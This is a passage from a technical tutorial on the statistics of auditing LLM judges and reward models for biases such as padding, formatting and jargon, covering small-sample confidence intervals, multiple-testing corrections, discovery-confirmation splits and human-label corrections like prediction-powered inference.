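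An auditor who finds a significant loss of ten points in a small audit can't tell from that result alone whether it is exaggerated, because a true loss of ten points would produce similar data. An outside estimate of the likely effect size helps, for instance one from larger audits of similar judges. If those audits suggest a loss of about three points, the ten-point result is more likely due to chance than to an unusually bad judge.

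Someone who repeats the audit and takes the invented result of six points at face value will calculate that 350 pairs give 80% power. If the true loss is three points, the actual power is 29%, and the second audit will probably find nothing significant. People might then conclude that the first result was a false alarm, when the weakness was real but smaller than reported. To avoid this, the second auditor can base the sample size on the margin, or on a loss near the lower end of the first interval, instead of on the original estimate.

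### Confidence intervals for fewer than 100 items

The usual formula for a confidence interval works well with 400 pairs and 64 flips, but it can fail badly with small samples. Suppose an audit has 15 pairs and none of the verdicts flips. The estimated loss and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. A bootstrap has the same problem because it resamples only the observed pairs, none of which flipped. Yet if padding flips 8% of verdicts, all of them losses, 15 pairs will contain no flips about 29% of the time.

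Arawjo ran simulations to see how often this kind of failure occurs. He generated data with known true differences, calculated a 95% interval for each sample and counted how often the interval contained the true difference, a figure known as coverage. Some of the data were synthetic, with many different patterns of agreement between two sets of verdicts, including very lopsided ones. The rest were samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks. For right-or-wrong verdicts on the same items, he found:

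| Pairs | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Bootstrap, benchmark data | Bonett–Price, synthetic data | Bonett–Price, benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 83.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for such data, adds one loss and one gain to the observed flips and two to the number of pairs, then applies the usual formula. For 15 pairs without a flip, it runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 16, a much more reasonable summary of what so few pairs can show. For the invented audit, it gives 2.1 to 9.9 points, the same as the usual formula after rounding. It contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every simulated situation, whereas the bootstrap interval did so only 1% of the time in the worst one.

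The benchmark data support Arawjo's warning against bootstrap intervals for 15 or 30 pairs, but suggest it is too strict for 80 or 100, where the bootstrap's coverage was 94.9% and 95.5%. The poor results at 80 and 100 pairs come from the synthetic data, which deliberately include extreme patterns, such as one where 52% of the verdicts differ and all the differences go the same way. Still, an auditor seldom knows in advance how lopsided the flips will be. The Bonett–Price interval is just as easy to calculate, and its main drawback is that it is wider, averaging about 26 points in the synthetic data compared with 19 for the bootstrap.

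Numerical scores are easier to handle. For differences between continuous scores, the ordinary t-interval covered the true average 94.9% of the time with 15 synthetic items and 93.7% with 15 benchmark items. The bootstrap covered it 91.7% and 90.6% of the time. Arawjo's preferred interval for such scores, which transforms them to keep the limits within the possible range, did only slightly better than the t-interval.

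The interval and the p-value may lead to different conclusions when a result is close to the threshold, because they use different approximations. Arawjo therefore pairs the Bonett–Price interval with the mid-p version of McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon test had slightly more power in his simulations but contradicted the interval about three times as often.

A small audit gives wide intervals even when their coverage is accurate. With a flip rate of 16%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 11 points for 50 pairs and 20 points for 15 pairs. An audit of this size can detect a judge that almost always prefers the padded answer, but if the margin is three points, it cannot show whether the loss exceeds the margin unless the effect is very large.

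## Testing many conditions, and searching for weaknesses before testing them

The invented audit tested one condition, but most real audits test several. Ye and colleagues looked for twelve biases in six judges, up to 72 combinations. Suppose the auditor of the 400 pairs had tried padding and nineteen other edits, including typing errors, tables, translations and a more formal tone, and padding had produced the smallest p-value, 0.004. This result would be weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single planned test.

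### How false alarms accumulate

If all twenty null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm at the 0.05 threshold. The chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A single test of a true null hypothesis gives a p-value of 0.004 or less once in 250 times. In a set of twenty such tests, at least one gives a p-value that low about 8% of the time.

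The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. Some corrections keep this rate below 5%. Others control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the weaknesses reported.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests the threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false alarm can't be greater than the sum of the individual chances, 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, however the tests are related. Padding doesn't meet this threshold, and neither do any of the four versions of McNemar's test from the earlier table, although the mid-p version is close at 0.0026.

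Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer weaknesses:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, the next with 0.05 / 18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and report only the conditions before it.

The thresholds can loosen because each rejected null hypothesis leaves fewer that might still be true. This doesn't help padding, because the smallest p-value is compared with the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

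The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. To keep it at 5%, the auditor does the following:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / 20, which gives thresholds of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and report that condition and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of them were above their own thresholds.

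Padding can therefore pass if other conditions also have small p-values. It is enough for the second smallest to be at most 0.005, or the third at most 0.0075, or the tenth at most 0.025. Here is one case in which it passes:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (padding) | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
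| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 to 20 | above 0.05 | 0.0031 to 0.05 | 0.0125 to 0.05 |

Holm's method stops at once and reports no weaknesses. Benjamini–Hochberg reports three, because the third p-value is below its threshold. If that p-value had been 0.008, Benjamini–Hochberg would have reported none, even though the data on padding would be the same.

A false discovery rate of 5% means that the share of false findings on a list of reported weaknesses averages 5% over many audits. It does not mean that each reported weakness has a 95% chance of being real, and those with the least evidence are the most doubtful. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls this rate, suits an auditor who wants a list of problems to investigate further. Holm is safer when a single false claim would do serious harm, for instance if a developer will discard the judge because of it.

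### When the tests share data

The tests in an audit are rarely independent, because the auditor usually compares every edited version with the same unedited run. If the judge did unusually well in that run by chance, its accuracy will seem to fall under every condition. For a judge whose verdicts vary only by chance, any two of the twenty test statistics have a correlation of about 0.5 because they share the run. The chance of at least one false alarm then drops from 64% to about 42%. The average number of false alarms is still one per audit, so when they occur, there tend to be more of them.

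Bonferroni and Holm remain valid here but are stricter than necessary. An extension of the sign-flip test can take the correlation into account:

1. For each question, draw one random sign and apply it to that question's differences under all twenty conditions.
2. Recalculate the twenty test statistics and keep the one furthest from zero.
3. Repeat this B times and calculate p = (c + 1) / (B + 1) as before, where c counts the repetitions in which that statistic is at least as far from zero as the one for padding.

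With correlations of about 0.5, padding's z of 3.0 would have a corrected p-value of about 0.04, compared with 0.05 for independent tests. So padding could pass, but only if the auditor chose this method before seeing that Holm's method gave a negative result.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some common forms of positive dependence. To cover every form of dependence, the auditor has to divide the procedure's thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, and then none of the conditions in the table would pass. Even where the usual guarantee holds, correlation between tests makes single audits less predictable, because most will contain no false weaknesses and a few will contain many.

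### Giving some groups of conditions more weight

An auditor may expect real weaknesses to be more common among some kinds of edit than others. Ang Li and Rina Foygel Barber (2019) developed a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that learns such differences from the data. For conditions in groups, it works roughly like this:

1. In each group, count the p-values above 0.5 and double the number. True null hypotheses produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them land above 0.5, while real effects seldom do. The doubled count therefore estimates how many null hypotheses in the group are true.
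2. Divide this by the size of the group to get the estimated share of true null hypotheses.
3. Multiply each p-value by its group's share and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the results.

Suppose eight of the twenty edits change length or layout, and only one of their p-values is above 0.5. Doubling that count gives an estimated share of 2/8, or 0.25. The other twelve edits introduce typing errors, and six of their p-values are above 0.5, so their estimated share is 12/12, or 1. Padding's weighted p-value is 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001, which is below 0.0025, so padding passes even if no other edit has a similarly small p-value.

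The weights come from the same p-values as the test, so the false discovery rate can rise slightly above 5%. Li and Barber show that the excess is small when there are few groups and many tests, but eight tests are not many. If three of the eight p-values had been above 0.5, the weight would have been 0.75, and padding would again have needed support from other conditions. The auditor also has to define the groups in advance, because it would be easy to draw a group around the smallest p-values afterwards.

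### Which tests belong to the family

Ten conditions, three judges, two datasets, two prompts and two metrics give 240 possible tests and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0002. Whether the auditor needs to correct for all 240 depends on the claim. The family of tests to correct for should include every test whose result could have led to that claim.

A developer who uses one judge and worries only about padding needs one test, regardless of what other people test. If the claim is that a judge has at least one weakness, the family of tests includes every condition tried on that judge. An auditor who tries five prompts and reports the one with the worst result has to count all five. When several metrics, such as accuracy and average score, measure the same effect, naming one as the main outcome in advance is usually better than correcting for all of them.

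A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. To claim that padding lowers accuracy on both datasets, the auditor needs a significant result at the 0.05 level on each. If the claim is false, the null hypothesis is true for at least one dataset, and the auditor would make the claim only if the test on that dataset gave a false alarm, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Similarly, to claim that no condition lowers a judge's accuracy by more than the margin, the judge has to pass an uncorrected non-inferiority test for each condition. If a developer instead ran 240 ordinary tests with a Bonferroni threshold, weaknesses would be very hard to detect, so finding none would be weak evidence that the judge has none.

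Pooling several judges into one family can also mislead when the auditor uses Benjamini–Hochberg. Suppose judge A has fifteen obvious weaknesses among twenty conditions and judge B has none. With all forty tests in one family, A's fifteen discoveries raise the threshold for the next p-value to 16 × 0.05 / 40 = 0.02. The auditor then has about a one-in-three chance of reporting at least one false weakness for judge B. One false entry in a list of sixteen is acceptable by the method's standard, but not to someone who wants to know about judge B. Treating each judge's tests as a separate family would keep that risk at 5% for B.

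### One p-value in families of seven and twenty

One of Soumik's results on remedies for judge bias shows how much the choice of family can matter. He studied five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. He first measured their biases on pairs of answers written to be equivalent, so the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other.

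The strongest bias was towards answers with headings, lists and bold type over the same content in plain prose, ranging from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The bias towards longer answers ranged from −0.12 for Claude to 0.44 for Llama. Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but on 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts. Position bias was at most 0.04, though he measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie.

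He then tested the remedies on the 400 pairs with human verdicts, which come from MT-Bench. The main remedies were judging each pair in both orders, a scoring guide with five criteria, written step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of all three. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human one:

| Judge | No remedy | Both orders | Scoring guide | Step-by-step reasoning | Combination |
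|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning changed 62 of Claude's verdicts from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong, for a McNemar p-value of 0.004. Soumik writes that this result survives Holm's correction over seven tests. His table of McNemar results, which marks the comparisons that survive Holm over twenty tests, does not mark it. Both statements are correct:

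| Family | Rank of the result | Holm threshold | Survives at p = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tests, without Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083 | Yes |
| Nine tests listed in the table | 3 | 0.05 / 7 = 0.0071 | Yes |
| All twenty combinations of judge and remedy | 3 | 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028 | No |

Twenty is the most defensible of the three. The nine listed tests cover the best remedy for each judge and some "additional strategies of interest", so he apparently chose them after seeing how all the remedies had done. The less successful remedies were still part of that selection, even though they aren't listed. He also ran four more remedies, which would make the family even larger.

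The result also depends on the test and the correction. A mixed model fitted to the same verdicts gives a p-value of 0.0009, which survives Holm correction over all twenty. This p-value is probably lower because the model averages the noise across remedies, and step-by-step reasoning flipped many of Claude's verdicts. The paper therefore reports three surviving results in some places and two in others. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the McNemar p-values would keep four, including this one.

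The remedy may still work despite failing Holm's correction, and a second test by Soumik gives better evidence of this than any correction could. It repeated the comparison on 200 new pairs of a different kind, taken from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87% (p < 0.0001).

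Some other gains on MT-Bench did not carry over to LLMBar. The combination had helped Llama on MT-Bench but lowered its accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Judging in both orders lowered accuracy for every judge, at least partly because one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so a tie always counts as wrong. Llama lost 6.5 points this way (p = 0.002). That loss remains significant after a Holm correction over the twenty LLMBar tests, but would not if the correction also covered the twenty MT-Bench tests.

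### 330 tests with about ten cases each

Basu and Chakraborty tested each of their eleven models against the 5% noise baseline in each of 30 areas (ten fields and three kinds of swap), and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to the 330 results. But with most models seeing only ten cases per area, the correction leaves very little chance of detecting anything:

| Flips in ten cases | p-value | Other results needed to pass |
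|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0115 | At least 76 tests with p-values this low |
| 4 | 0.0010 | At least 7 tests with p-values this low |
| 5 | 0.00006 | None |

The models flipped 140 decisions in total, so there cannot be 76 tests with three or more flips. A test could pass only if four or five of its ten decisions had flipped. A model with a true flip rate of 20% in an area would reach at least four flips about 12% of the time and at least five about 3% of the time. A failed individual test is therefore almost no evidence in a model's favour. Each main finding pools the eleven models and so draws on about 110 cases.

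For a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty planned 50 cases per area and claim 80% power to detect a flip rate of 10%. With that sample size and flip rate, the exact binomial test has only about 38% power, even before the correction.

### Searches that leave no count

All these corrections require the number of tests, which an auditor often can't know. Suppose an auditor reads a judge's wrong verdicts, notices that many of the winning answers sound very formal, and tests the judge for a preference for formality on the same items. The auditor runs only one test, but would have noticed lists, apologies or long words just as readily if those had been common in the winning answers. If the auditor implicitly compared 100 features and the judge had no weakness for any of them, the smallest p-value would be below 0.01 about 63% of the time. A language model that searches for patterns has the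 same problem on a larger scale, because it can consider far more features and nobody can list the ones it dismissed.

The solution is to search for weaknesses in one set of data and test them on another. Chance patterns in the discovery data won't systematically reappear in new data, so the family includes only the hypotheses the auditor tests on the new data. Even if the search had considered thousands of features, a p-value of 0.004 in the confirmation test would remain significant after Holm's correction if it were the smallest of up to twelve. The confirmation data also give a fairer estimate of the effect, since the discovery estimate is usually too large for the reasons given earlier.

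A valid split requires some care:

- The auditor has to divide the data by question, so that answers to the same question don't appear in both sets.
- The choices that the auditor fixes before any test, such as the wording of the edit, have to be final before anyone sees the judge's verdicts on the confirmation set.
- If the auditor revises the hypothesis after a failed confirmation, the revised version needs new data again.

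Using half of the 400 pairs for the search, leaving 200 for the test, would raise the smallest loss that the audit can detect with 80% power from 5.6 to 7.9 points. It is usually better to keep all 400 for one stage and collect new pairs for the other, because running a judge on more items costs little compared with the consequences of a false claim. The main expense is any human labelling the new pairs need.

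### How RewardExplainer finds candidate biases

*RewardExplainer* automates the search for weaknesses. It trains a language model, the explainer, to propose why a reward model scored one of two responses higher, for example "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A second model then edits both responses to test the proposal. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. Proposals that pass both checks become examples of good explanations for further training.

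To find biases, the researchers sampled 50 response pairs for each reward model and kept a proposal only if it met two conditions: the reward model disagreed with the human preference on that pair, and both edits moved the score in the expected direction. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then merged and filtered the remaining proposals. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six candidate biases:

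- padding that repeats the content
- polished, prestigious wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics nobody asked about
- unusually assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

These are plausible, but passing the filters is weak evidence for any one of them. An edit can pass however small the change in score. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score, 25% of irrelevant proposals will pass both checks by luck. If the reward model disagreed with people on 15 of the 50 pairs and the explainer made three proposals for each, about 11 of the 45 proposals would pass even if none of them mattered. An earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes had a 19% pass rate for RM-Mistral-7B, no better than chance under this simple model. The trained explainers reached 43% to 45%, so many of their proposals probably describe something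 real, but we can't tell which from the pass rate.

The edits can also change more than the proposed feature. In one published example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and a confused response mentions that they have wings. The proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. To add it, the editing model inserts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. The reward model may well prefer direct answers, but the edit also added the correct answer, which could explain the higher score.

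The researchers checked the six biases on new data only indirectly. They took responses that people had rejected, rewrote each to show one of the biases, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The difference of 2.5 points suggests that the list as a whole was useful, but one or two of the six biases could still be false positives.

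A direct check would have needed little extra work. After filtering, the researchers had 775 rewritten responses for this reward model, or about 130 per bias. They could have used the original reward model to score each response before and after the rewrite, then run a paired test for each bias with Holm's correction across the six. About 130 pairs are enough to detect an average change of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, even at Holm's strictest threshold.

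In *RewardExplainer* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), language models repeatedly propose and check hypotheses about a reward model's biases. This repetition makes it more important to confirm the results on separate data, because each round can build on chance patterns that passed the previous round's checks.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches for superficial features that predict a label. One of its experiments examines RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, without using a judge. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that a response was the preferred one by up to 161. Length helped to predict the label even in a subset where all responses should count as equally good. A judge may or may not follow these patterns in the benchmark, and some may not be faults, because refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request. They are good hypotheses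 to test on a particular judge with new items.

### Training an auditor on separate prompts

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, separate the stages more strictly. They study confidence scores, which estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Such scores can be correct on average and still hide a predictable weakness. In their example, every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours.

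Their procedure uses one set of prompts to fit an improved score, a second to decide whether to adopt it, and a third to audit it for remaining errors. All answers to one prompt stay in the same set. The score and the features to be examined are final before the audit begins.

In simulations, Dey and colleagues also trained an auditor on 500 prompts to find where confidence was too high or too low. They then froze the auditor and used new prompts to test whether the errors were where it predicted. Only this one test needs to be counted, however many patterns training covered.

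Without the separation, false alarms would be common even in this simple simulation, where the auditor only has to compare four groups of prompts. If it made its predictions and tested them on the same data, the false-alarm rate would be about 43% by a rough calculation. With separate data, Dey and colleagues observed rates close to the intended 5% when there was no error to find. They also simulated scores that were five points too high for half of the prompts and five points too low for the other half. The table compares the trained auditor with a test that already knew which two groups to compare:

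| Prompts in the audit | Detected by the trained auditor | Detected when the groups were known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 19% |
| 500 | 47% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 89% | over 99% |

Having to find the groups reduces power, and a larger audit does not fully make up for this because the auditor always learned from the same 500 prompts. When the error was ten points instead of five, both approaches detected it at least 99% of the time with 500 audit prompts.

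Dey and colleagues checked their own test for excess false alarms in a further set of simulations, using Holm's correction over 280 comparisons. None of the excesses remained significant after correction. The correction makes an excess harder to detect, which favours the researchers because they hope to find none. With 2,000 simulated audits per setting, an observed false-alarm rate would have to reach roughly 7% to be significant at the strictest threshold, so a true rate of 6% would usually go undetected. They rightly add that the result does not prove the test valid in every setting, and recommend exact or sign-flip tests for small audits where the null hypothesis allows them.

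## Using human labels to tell a judge's error from a real difference in quality

A significant change in a judge's output may reflect a real difference in quality. For example, padding might clarify a confusing answer, which then deserves a higher score. To tell this from an error, the auditor needs reference labels, usually from people, for both the original and edited items.

### Splitting a change in score into quality and error

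Let S be the judge's score for an item, Q the score that the item deserves, and E the judge's error, S − Q. If the subscript 1 stands for the item with the condition and 0 for the item without it, then

S₁ − S₀ = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (E₁ − E₀)

The change in the judge's score between answers without a condition and answers with it equals the change in quality plus the change in the judge's error. Only the change in error is a weakness under that condition. A judge that gives every answer two points too many is inaccurate, but this error cancels because it is the same with and without the condition.

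The auditor doesn't need new labels when the change in quality is known, as when only the order of the answers changes or a program can check the result of a calculation. But the invented audit assumed that padding never made the worse answer better than the other. Suppose that people compare all 400 pairs again, with and without the padding, and don't know the judge's verdicts. They confirm the original labels for the unpadded pairs, but prefer the padded answer in 12 of the padded pairs. The judge had also switched to the padded answer in all 12.

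| Pairs in which the worse answer wins | Without padding | With padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the judge | 80 | 104 | +24 (6 points) |
| According to people | 0 | 12 | +12 (3 points) |
| Judge's error | 80 | 92 | +12 (3 points) |

Half of the apparent weakness was a real difference in quality. Twelve of the 44 losses were correct verdicts, which leaves 32 losses and 20 gains. The loss of accuracy is now three points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.5, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.10. Changing the labels of 3% of the pairs was enough to make this difference. People still have to check all 400 pairs, because checking only the 44 losses would find the cases where the judge was right to switch but miss those where it should have switched and didn't.

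An unchanged score can also hide an error. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a student adds style rules that make a program's written feedback shorter and raise its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, so it scores the new version 0.08 points lower. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would conclude that the rules had no effect. The simulation set the bias to almost cancel the gain, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

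### Five features, with 100 human-judged pairs for each

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) compared judges with people on five features of machine-written text: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewriting to produce one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people picked the better version in each pair or called a tie, and the majority decided. For vagueness, where the questions required knowledge of language-processing research, the three were the researchers themselves. The judges were four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

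The study reports skew, which is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the judge's choice differs from the human majority. A good judge should have a skew close to that of people, which may be far from 50%.

Structure and jargon show how misleading a judge's skew can be without human labels. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it just as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. An auditor who tested only the reward models' rates against 50% would have reported a weakness for structure and none for jargon.

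The reward models' miscalibration on jargon was just over 50%, and a judge choosing at random would disagree with people about as often. This fits judges whose choices between these versions are unrelated to what people prefer, so it would be wrong to say that the models favour jargon. Failing to penalise jargon is still a weakness, but a developer would probably look for a different cause than if the models actively preferred it.

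The gap between a judge's skew and people's skew is the number of disagreements in one direction minus the number in the other, while miscalibration counts both. The two measures are therefore related in the same way as the net loss of accuracy and the flip rate. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. The language-model judges, by contrast, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

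Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples that penalise each feature. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not preferred structure or sycophancy more often than people did, so the retraining had no excess preference to correct. Neither rise is significant, however, since each feature has at most 100 pairs. The small sample also makes the human figures imprecise. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, give or take ten points. The reward models' 60.1% is well outside that range.

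### Prediction-powered inference

Labelling every item in both conditions is expensive. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs human labels for only a random sample of the items:

estimated quality = average judge score on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge score) on the labelled items

The second part, the correction term, is the judge's average error with the sign reversed. If the judge scores the labelled answers half a point too high on average, the method subtracts half a point from the judge's average score for the unlabelled answers.

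The variance of this estimate, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, explain, is

(variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the judge's errors) / n

where N is the number of items with only a judge's score and n the number with a human label. N can be very large, because judge scores are cheap, so most of the uncertainty comes from the errors on the n labelled items. If the judge is poor, the estimate can be less precise than one based on the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this, at least in large samples, by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they follow the labels.

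To compare two conditions, the auditor applies the method to the differences between them. Suppose that across 2,000 pairs, padding raises the rate at which the judge picks the worse answer by six percentage points. People label another 200 pairs, both with and without padding. On these pairs, the judge's rate rises by seven points and people's by four, so the correction term is 4 − 7 = −3. The estimated change in quality is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

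A researcher using the judge to measure quality needs those three points, but an auditor needs the correction term, which is the change in the judge's error with its sign reversed. In this basic form, the correction term depends only on the labelled pairs, so running the judge on more pairs does not make it more precise. If the errors vary as much as in the invented audit, 200 labelled pairs give a 95% interval of about plus or minus five points.

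### High agreement does not prevent false findings

Many researchers check a judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no true difference between the conditions. For ratings on a five-point scale, he measured agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. False positives were most common when kappa was around 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually described as "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk of false positives, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time.

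A judge's scores contain random noise and may also contain a bias towards one condition. Less noise improves agreement with people but also makes the test more sensitive. The test will then detect the bias, which will look like a difference in quality. A very noisy judge may have the same bias, but the noise can hide it.

Dorner and colleagues prove how much bias a given level of agreement allows. If a judge's verdicts match the truth at rate r, its average can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. It could be too high in one condition and too low in the other, which would create a false difference of up to 2(1 − r). Even a judge that is right 97% of the time in both conditions could produce a false difference of six percentage points, as large as the whole effect in the invented audit.

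Arawjo gives an example using 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. The average human scores for the topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models from six providers scored the same essays, and he averaged their scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the panel's kappa with the human raters was 0.66, or "substantial agreement" on a common scale. Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), with essays on distance learning 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes.

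The cause was a small error that varied by topic. The panel scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and those about distance learning 0.06 points too low. You can't see this difference in a single agreement figure for all the topics. After a PPI correction based on the 120 labelled essays, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction 300 times with different essays in the labelled sample and got a significant result 5% of the time. He chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example doesn't show how often published findings are wrong for this reason.

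### How many labels, and how good a judge

For studies that use a judge to measure quality, Arawjo recommends the following:

- Choose the items for labelling at random, and in a paired design label the same items in every condition.
- Label at least 30 items per condition. The software's minimum of 15 items applies to labels too.
- Keep these items apart from any used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on the labelled items will seem more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.
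- Calculate ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. It should be at least 0.4. Below 0.2, the judge adds so little that the labels alone will do.

The value of ρ² determines how many extra labels the judge's scores are worth:

effective number of labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N)]

where N is now the total number of items. With 30 labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47, so the judge's scores are worth about 17 further labels.

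Dorner and colleagues show that this saving has a limit. However many items the judge scores, it multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), and no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. When the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. An extreme case shows why. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that calls every answer correct is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

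The limit applies to right-or-wrong scores and assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, a judge can save more human labels. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the judge more than halved the number of labels needed only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones.

These rules don't determine how many labels an audit needs. Thirty labelled pairs may be enough to keep a corrected test valid, but in the invented example they would measure the change in the judge's error only to within about 13 points. Detecting a three-point change with 80% power would take about 1,100 labelled pairs. A low ρ² doesn't justify skipping the audit if developers will use the judge anyway.

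### Correcting with the judge's error rates

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the auditor can also describe the judge by two error rates and work backwards from its verdicts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this approach to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance, α. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least α. Their test works as follows:

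1. On a small set with human labels, estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers that it flags.
2. Convert the tolerance into the share of answers that the judge would flag if the model failed exactly that often: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. Lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's verdicts and in the two estimated rates.
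4. Run the judge on a large unlabelled set and certify the model if the share of flagged answers is below the lowered threshold.

Suppose the tolerance is 25%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10%. The judge would then flag 30% of the answers from a model that only just fails the standard. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the threshold to 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. The auditor could use the 100 labels alone to certify a model with an observed failure rate below about 18%. So 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge add little, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the TPR and FPR, which are estimated from the 100 labels.

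Feng and colleagues prove that their test limits the rate of false certifications to the chosen level plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they claim, because with few labels the rate could be above 5%. In their experiments, the rate stayed under control. PPI usually had more power, but they say the advantage of their own method is that it shows which kind of mistake the judge makes.

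### One pooled error rate for two conditions

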